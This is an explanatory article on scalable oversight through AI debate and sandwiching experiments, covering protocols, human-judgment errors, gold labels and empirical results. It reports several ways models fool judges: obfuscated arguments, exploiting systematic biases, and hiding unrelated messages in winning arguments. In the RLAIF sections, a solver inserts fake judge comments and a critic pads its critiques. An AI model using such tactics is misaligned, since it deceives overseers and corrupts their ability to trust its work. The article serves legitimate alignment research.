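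Someone also has to choose M. Irving and colleagues think debate handles several lines of evidence well when they can be combined by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Bowkis and colleagues see no good way yet for debate to combine correlated evidence. For example, if M counts the papers that support a claim, and forty of them rely on the same faulty survey, M will count the survey's error forty times.

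### Arguments too long to refute

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which of Alice's sub-claims is false. Real debaters will have limited computing power. According to Li and colleagues, Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that one debater can then easily produce a dishonest argument that an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently refute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

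Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a 1,000-step derivation that contains one error. Bob may know the conclusion is false because he solved the problem another way, but not know where the error is. If he challenges one step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and rules for Alice, just as the judge would if the whole derivation were correct.

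*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solves the problem for computations that an honest debater can carry out in a polynomial number of steps. One debater goes through the computation step by step, and the other can redo each step and objects as soon as one is wrong. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one can use exponentially more steps.

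The new protocol also works when the computation involves chance, which the original protocol could not handle. If steps are random, a dishonest Alice could choose outcomes that suit her, each plausible on its own but very unlikely as a sequence. Alice therefore states only the probability that the next bit is 1. The debaters then generate two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines the bit, so neither debater can control it alone. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated samples.

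The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be enormous. It depends on K, a bound on how strongly small changes in the oracle's probabilities can affect the final answer. With K = 1, Holland and colleagues' formula requires at least about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The guarantee describes how the required resources grow, but gives little indication of how much an actual debate would need.

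A bigger limitation is that the honest debater has to be able to run the whole computation. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims for ten levels, there are about 9 × 10¹⁹ final questions. The same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to handle problems like this. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong, even if he can't find the flaw in her argument. According to Li and colleagues, this works for problems that split stably enough that small errors in the parts don't overturn the overall answer.

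### Checking a quarter, or checking everything

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. All sides agreed that the assumption counts as justified if most published papers in the area are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a lie. Ten independent picks would catch her about 95% of the time.

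If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single lie would make the majority false. Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by checking one of those papers at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, Alice also loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

An honest Alice would also lose if the true count was 50 and she had no more robust argument. An ideal judge with unlimited time could read all 99 papers and agree with her, so optimal play in this protocol can fail to reach a conclusion that an ideal judge would reach. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, since an argument built on fuzzy human judgments is suspicious if changing one of them defeats it. That seems reasonable for a research literature, but it would be a strange rule for a close election, where a one-vote majority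 decides the result.

The protocol measures sensitivity with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that make the total for all sub-claims as small as possible, and that total is ρ. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her lies would flip it, so the lies have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers ρ is about 3.9, but it rises to 50 when there are only 50.

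Bob never needs to know which sub-claims are false. But when every step of an argument must hold, ρ equals the number of steps, so the 1,000-step derivation has a ρ of 1,000. The protocol either excludes obfuscated arguments like this one or, if the limit on ρ is high enough to allow them, needs far more resources to handle them.

When Alice has to split the sub-claims again, the chances of catching a false claim at each level multiply together. With d levels and a ρ of at most 4 at each, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4^d. For three levels that is 1 in 64, so 293 runs would catch a false claim at least 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 human verdicts.

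### How strong the guarantees are

In this protocol honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a sturdy enough argument always wins, and Bob's sampling rule works against any lie. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, called Stackelberg after games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Bob has a winning response to every dishonest strategy Alice might commit to, but that response may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. Similarly, every fixed choice in rock-paper-scissors has a reply that beats it, but no choice beats everything.

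Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable with dominant strategies. Without them, Alice may move on to a new lie while Bob is still learning to answer the old one. Irving and colleagues had worried about a related cycle in which both sides become honest and forget how to expose lies, so one of them can start lying again. The new guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average, so its debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions.

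Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, with access to people's verdicts but not to how they reach them. When every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, finding a flaw reliably takes on the order of ρ^d questions. In the three-level example, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 questions. With fewer, there is always some set of changed answers that would flip the conclusion but that the checker would probably miss. A better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption, but the classical way to do that requires something like reading the code behind a person's judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

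Another measure, debate query complexity, counts the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number can be very small. If Alice writes out the result of every gate in a circuit with about a million gates, Bob can name a faulty one in 20 bits, and the judge reads three more to check that gate's output against its two inputs. In general, for problems that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input's length. This is consistent with the lower bound of Li and colleagues because Bob is all-powerful here and already knows where the fault is, whereas their Bob must find it by asking people.

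### When the small judgments are wrong

All these theorems treat the human verdicts as correct, but people can make mistakes. Random mistakes are the easier problem. If people answer the final question wrongly 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of those 293 runs. Taking a majority vote of several people each time would mostly fix this. Zhang and colleagues study a human checker who can make mistakes and describe the same trade-off, in which each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to fail.

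Systematic errors are harder to remove because good debaters will look for them. Irving and colleagues saw this in a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only the bright parts of the image, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

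Irving and Askell suggest that debate would correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the biases of judges below it. They offer this as an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some human errors without knowing where they are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Before the debate, one debater, Bob, chooses a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions, and he may replace the human answer to any marked question the debate reaches. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, his opponent, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors. Bob's rule would be too large to write down, so the post suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to determine whether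 to reject each answer. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

The fraction ε could be measured on the questions people normally receive or on those that trained debaters steer them towards. People might be right about 99% of everyday questions and wrong about nearly every odd question on which a debate ends. Measuring ε on everyday questions also gives Bob too much power, because all the questions that bear on one report could fit within his 1%. He could then overrule every answer Alice needs, even when she is right. A commenter made a similar point about the question of whether a particular computer program ever stops. Developers can avoid this by measuring ε on the questions that debates reach, but they must then assume that people are mostly right about those.

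The researcher Wei Dai asked how anybody could check ε, the allowance for human error, when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that for some questions a developer can pay teams with more expertise and time to produce better answers, then compare. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until debates stop being useful and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this isn't a great option, and it would make ε depend on how large it can be while debates remain useful.

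A jury might have fewer systematic errors than one judge. If eleven jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. According to theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and diverse juries may help. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a broader paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, includes biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

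Diversity matters because jurors who share mistakes add little, as with the copies of Hugh. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error,

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)c] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is now each judge's error rate, and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the variance is the same as for two independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found such strong correlations among language models that the best single model outperformed the panel. People from different backgrounds might overlap less. Even so, a debater who needs a majority will search for arguments that fool most of the jury at once, so jurors who err independently on ordinary questions may not do so in a debate.

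Even when the verdict is correct, Alice may have many winning arguments, and Holland and colleagues show that she can choose among them to convey information unrelated to the question. In the protocol they studied, she can convey only a little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and she can still win. Similarly, an agent defending the job-training report could win honestly while picking examples that make the office fonder of a particular contractor.

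### Questions of value

In a dispute about the log, an honest debater can point to the relevant page. Suppose instead that the office asks whether to keep funding a program that raises most participants' earnings by $300 a year but lowers a few people's by $5,000. Alice and Bob can break this question into smaller ones too, one of which might be whether a $5,000 loss for one person outweighs $300 gains for twenty others.

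The game has a definite value once the judge, the rules and the number of statements are fixed. Optimal play can improve on the judge's first reaction. If the judge has forgotten the people who lose money, the debater who benefits from mentioning them will do so. Irving and Askell imagine a debate about whether to interview a job applicant. An argument based on the applicant's name would come across as obviously racist, and at least some judges would reject it.

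But the game would also have a definite value if the judge always sided with whoever spoke last, so an equilibrium doesn't have to reflect anything the judge would endorse after thinking it over. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since a debate isn't working if the opinion is still swinging at the end. This would detect a judge who follows the last speaker, but not one who starts with a prejudice and never changes their mind.

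The judge might also call the $5,000 loss worse when hearing about one named person, and the lost gains worse when reading a table of averages. Each debater would use whichever description helped, and neither could reveal a page that shows which answer is the mistake. This is also a problem for Irving's proposal, which assumes that people are wrong on only a small fraction of questions. For a question of value, someone has to define "wrong". The obvious definition is disagreeing with what the person would say on reflection, but the debate was supposed to supply that standard.

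Irving and Askell expect people to disagree about some actions even at reflective equilibrium. When an AI recognizes such a question, they want it to choose an action that is reasonable on either view or return the question to people. The debate game allows for this because Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that a question has no confident answer, provided the opponent can't show otherwise. In the funding case, Alice could win by showing that the answer depends on how the office weighs large losses for a few people against small gains for many, which the office would have to decide itself.

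## Can expert answers stand in for idealized judgment in experiments?

A theorem about debate can assume that every question has a correct answer, but an experimenter needs the actual answers to score a judge. Nobody can observe what an overseer would conclude with unlimited time and help, so researchers use gold labels. These usually come from experts or an automatic check, and the judge doesn't see them. If help from an AI brings the judge's answers closer to the labels, the researchers count that as progress towards idealized judgment.

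### A model between two groups of people

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the best-known design, called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than a group of non-experts and less than a group of experts. For example, software engineers train a model to write short programs, using their own demonstrations and feedback. Then people who can't code try to train their own model, using whatever AI help they can devise. They succeed if it performs as well as the engineers' model.

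The experts must take no part in the second stage, and the non-experts may not consult anything the experts have written. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any person, except that the experts can check the result afterwards. The long-term aim is a method that works on the first attempt across many tasks, so that developers could rely on it when no experts can check the result.

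### The first experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test at Anthropic. They simplified it by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

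Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had beaten the model unaided and so hardly counted as a non-expert. The others scored as follows:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
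| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (MMLU, estimated) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but still fell well short of the experts. They were also overconfident. When the participants' combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, an advantage that a real overseer would lack. Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept and did not think chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems.

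### Performance gap recovered

A common way to express such results is the performance gap recovered, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined for experiments without people. They trained a small model on gold labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, and another copy of the large model on gold labels to see how well it could do. Then

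performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the small model's score, "student" is the score of the large model it taught, and "ceiling" is the score of the large model taught with gold labels. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from gold labels. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with a training method that encouraged it to trust its own confident predictions.

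The same formula applies to the participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, with experts as the ceiling. On MMLU they recovered (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or 0.55 of the gap, and on QuALITY 0.63. The MMLU figure depends heavily on the estimated expert score of 90%. If experts would actually score 80%, the participants recovered 0.80 of the gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure breaks down when the weak supervisor scores above the ceiling.

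### Judges who simply trust the model

A judge can also recover much of the gap without doing any oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that participants did worse on MMLU questions when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. This suggests that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

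Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person got four questions with two options each. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it had answered exactly three of the four correctly beforehand. People scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model, which closed 0.36 of the gap between their score alone and a perfect score. Accepting all of the model's original answers would have scored 75% and closed 0.44 of the gap, so the participants' efforts to check the model made the answers slightly worse.

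More recent benchmarks try to stop trust from passing as oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything will look accurate as long as models mostly tell the truth. They measure how much an agent gains by being truthful:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

The measure is ln p(true) − ln p(false), where p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an agent argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is 0 and the agent has no reason to be honest. The measure still requires a gold label for which answer is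 true. It also relies on models that researchers have told to lie, which may lie less skillfully than a system with its own reasons to deceive.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) address the problem through scoring. Their judge marks a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, and they score the judge separately on right answers and on wrong answers, then average the two scores. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is 75% accurate but scores only 0.43 out of 1, because it never catches a wrong answer.

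### Where gold labels come from

The source of the labels determines what kind of advantage the experts have over the judge.

| Source | What the judge lacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert exam questions | Specialist knowledge | The experts may be wrong |
| Reading questions with a hidden or time-limited text | Access to the text, or time to read it | Half an hour with the text would close the gap |
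| Mathematics, code and puzzles | Skill at the task | A program must be able to check the answer |
| Planted errors | Knowledge of where the error is | Real systems may make different errors |

Reading questions are the most artificial of these tasks, but their labels come closest to an idealized judgment. The answer key for QuALITY gives roughly what an ordinary educated reader would conclude with more time, while an exam's answer key gives what someone other than that reader would conclude.

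Automatic checks don't rely on anyone's opinion. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, after finding that most other benchmarks were too easy for current models or had too many doubtful labels. A faulty program can still pass its test cases. A computer-checked proof is more reliable, but it can be far too long for any judge to follow. Anthropic has announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote largely on its own over 11 days. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem.

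Planted errors can show whether a judge was right for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, each of which experts either confirmed as correct or checked to identify what was wrong. Some of the arguments about computer programs reach the right verdict on the program but misidentify its errors. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would score a judge convinced by such an argument as correct, even though the judge might well be wrong about the next program.

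### When the gold label is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows how label errors can accumulate. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts, offering prizes of up to $5,000 each (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Graduate-level reviewers then examined only the questions that leading models had failed to answer.

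A filter like this is more likely to keep questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and reviewers would then have to find the faulty ones.

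They evidently missed many. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse judged about 29% of those answers to be wrong or misleading, and that experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI estimated the error rate at 18% in its own check.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, so these figures don't mean that most of the answers were wrong. But where the question or answer itself needed correcting, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% after the corrections. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to help find suspect labels, with experts making the final decisions. This is a sensible way to find mistakes,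 but it makes the labels somewhat less independent of the systems they are supposed to test.

One of their corrections concerns a technique in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the larger model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original expert answered slightly less than always, because real hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed the answer to always, as the mathematics implies. Each answer is defensible under a different reading of the question.

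GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a better record. It includes only questions that two other experts both answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear mistake. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.), annotators judged 382 of the 396 samples based on GPQA Diamond to be reliable, compared with 222 of 319 based on a set of medical questions chosen to be difficult for models.

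Wrong labels matter less if they are random. Suppose a random tenth of the labels on yes-or-no questions are wrong. Someone whose true accuracy is a will then have a measured accuracy of 0.1 + 0.8a. Both differences in the formula for performance gap recovered shrink by the same factor, so the result doesn't change. But if experts and non-experts share a misconception, an assistant that corrects it will lower the judge's score.

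### Experts are not the overseer on reflection

Even a perfect answer key would leave out many of the questions for which people want idealized judgment. GPQA Diamond's filter removes most questions on which experts disagree, and Humanity's Last Exam prohibits open-ended questions and subjective interpretation. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues could not accept as they stood, reviewers usually found the mathematics answers clearly right or wrong, but they marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the humanities and social science answers as uncertain.

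Experts also have their own interests and values. Bowman and colleagues assume that their experts will make a good-faith effort, which is reasonable for an exam but harder to guarantee when the experts have a stake in the answer. For the job-training report, a statistician could supply a good label for whether the subgroup result is sound evidence, but the office decides whether to keep funding the program. If an official agreed with the statistician about the funding too, that would count as a success in a sandwiching experiment, even if the official had only deferred to someone who seemed cleverer.

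Some evidence suggests that help works differently on questions without settled answers. Bowman and colleagues' participants found the model useful for facts about a story, but it tended to invent things when they asked about the story's message. Burns and colleagues' large models recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. One reviewer of Cotra's proposal praised it but expected it to miss the hardest ethical problems, because people largely agree on how to judge medical advice.

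### Beyond the experts

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model. By the time "Humanity's Last Exam" came out in January 2026, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, the level Bowman and colleagues had used as their estimate of expert performance. The MMLU half of their experiment would no longer work with a current model.

Cotra suggested that if a model could pick stocks better than any analyst, researchers could give both analysts and ordinary people the best available AI help and see whether the two groups trained equally good models. Researchers could also compare these models with one trained on how stocks performed over the following year. Cotra thought hindsight was useful for research but too open to tampering to be the main way to train very capable systems.

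Cotra mainly hoped that a method that had worked across many subjects and levels of expertise would keep working just above the level of the best humans. Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Current models learned from text that already contains expert-level work, so their knowledge may be easier to bring out than knowledge no human has written down. A future model may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make it more likely to learn to reproduce them.

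These problems mostly weaken the evidence from successes. A failure on labeled questions can still be informative, because developers have little reason to trust a method where nobody knows the answer if it can't help people with settled questions of law or medicine. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, for example, people who knew the model was fallible and had advice on how to question it still did worse than the model alone. But failures can also mislead. Bad labels can make a good method look useless, and a method that fails when an official is asked about Lojban grammar, where the official has nothing to contribute, might still work on questions about the office's priorities, where the official knows something the model doesn't.

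## How close do real judges come to the right answer in debates?

Debate experiments usually give the judge two possible answers and compare the verdict with a gold label. Many also include a consultancy condition, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend one answer, often the wrong one.

In studies up to 2024, debate helped most when the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled human debaters argued about short stories and showed the judge brief quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Guessing would score 50%, and every untimed reader had answered the chosen questions correctly, so debate closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and reading the story. When GPT-4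 argued instead of humans, debate did no better than consultancy. AI debaters did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy when the adviser's side was random, but results were mixed when compared with a judge who answered alone.

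### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested 507 judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it paid for research into them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the technology in general, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

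Each person picked a claim before and after reading the arguments. For people judging a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), but the judges became more confident.

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With about a hundred people in each of the five conditions, the margin of error on any one figure is about ten points. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so the two groups' final scores differ by less than their changes do. No outside expert checked the claims, so some of the gold labels could be wrong.

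The judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Verdicts were right 75% of the time when the judge stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could keep only those verdicts, but would lose nearly three-quarters of the data.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into group verdicts. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method they tried with human judges.

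That is roughly what one would expect from pooling weak judges. These judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate. Even if their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right only about 67% of the time, and it would take about fifty people to reach 95%.

Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. When small groups talked for a few minutes after the debate, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. After discussion with two AI models, each defending one of the claims, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

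Discussion sometimes made AI juries less accurate. Carro and colleagues built three-member panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to start from the false general belief. A lone juror with the right belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong belief switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those jurors also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas caused the improvement. Going from three jurors to seven did not reliably improve accuracy in any setup.

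### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they had not read, then named the culprit. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious.

The researchers left four of the 68 debates unchanged. In the other 64, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions were padded, some used professional jargon, some relied on logical fallacies, and some made heavy use of whatever the judge had heard first. The researchers applied each trick equally often to the true accusation and the false one. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it.

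On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). With a trick, an accusation that would have convinced half the judges would convince about 59% of them. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used a trick, and they were less likely to agree with that side than the other participants were (48% against 63%).

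Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and some of the difference may come from the stories. Averaging the two figures gives an overall accuracy of only about 52%. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who talked about things like motive. Directing judges to the physical evidence might help, although the people who noticed it may simply have been better judges.

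Carro and colleagues compared people before and after a debate, whereas Liu and colleagues compared people who had read different versions of one, so their results are compatible. A debate can inform judges and still leave them open to rhetoric. As a rough illustration, suppose a debate raises a judge's accuracy from 41% to 58%, and tricks on the false side then lower it by 9 points. The judge's final accuracy is 49%, better than before the debate but no better than guessing. If both sides use the tricks equally well, the effects may largely cancel.

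The word "compromised" in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper seems too strong. The study had no comparison group in which judges heard from a single adviser, who could use the same tricks unopposed. The researchers also rewrote one side's arguments without changing the other side's speeches, so no debate included a reply to the trick, which is the defense that debate is supposed to provide. However, the researchers devised these tricks themselves, and a debater trained on thousands of verdicts might find more effective ones.

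### When a critic helps an AI judge

Human judges are too slow and expensive for most training, so a developer would probably use an AI judge instead. Carro and colleagues got mixed results from AI judges that answered without instructions about what to believe. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which just missed statistical significance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

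Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a copy of the same model acts as a critic, either agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker judge then marks the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

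Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, and only in those, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

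The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. The judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized what each side had argued. In the successful pairings, judges kept checking at high rates.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points, while rejections of correct solutions stayed about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

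Five pairings are too few to be sure of the rule, and the critic's advantage and the judge's diligence were present or absent together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added a mathematics setting and described the condition differently, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The difference matters for future systems. A superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge at spotting errors, which would meet the first condition, but the judge might still be unable to check the criticism.

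### Training against the judge

The studies so far left the debaters' weights alone, so the debaters had no chance to learn what a particular judge falls for. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which again relied on texts hidden from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model on competition mathematics, with no hidden text. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

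One Gemini model acted as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued against it. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, then gave eight verdicts. If six accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with training the solver on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the true answers.

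| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Measured by performance gap recovered, debate closed about 45% of the distance between the judge alone and the true answers. The absolute gain is small, and the evidence for it is three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall, much as in Wang's experiment on judge hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy peaks, so keeping it steady matters more than the two extra points.

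The solver trained without a critic learned some crude tricks. It added comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and more than halfway through training nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training with a critic seems to have prevented much of this, although Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand how.

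### Critics that hack the judge

Adding a critic also adds a second model that can fool the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic's messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. They think a critic will hack the judge by default unless developers impose some restriction of this kind. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

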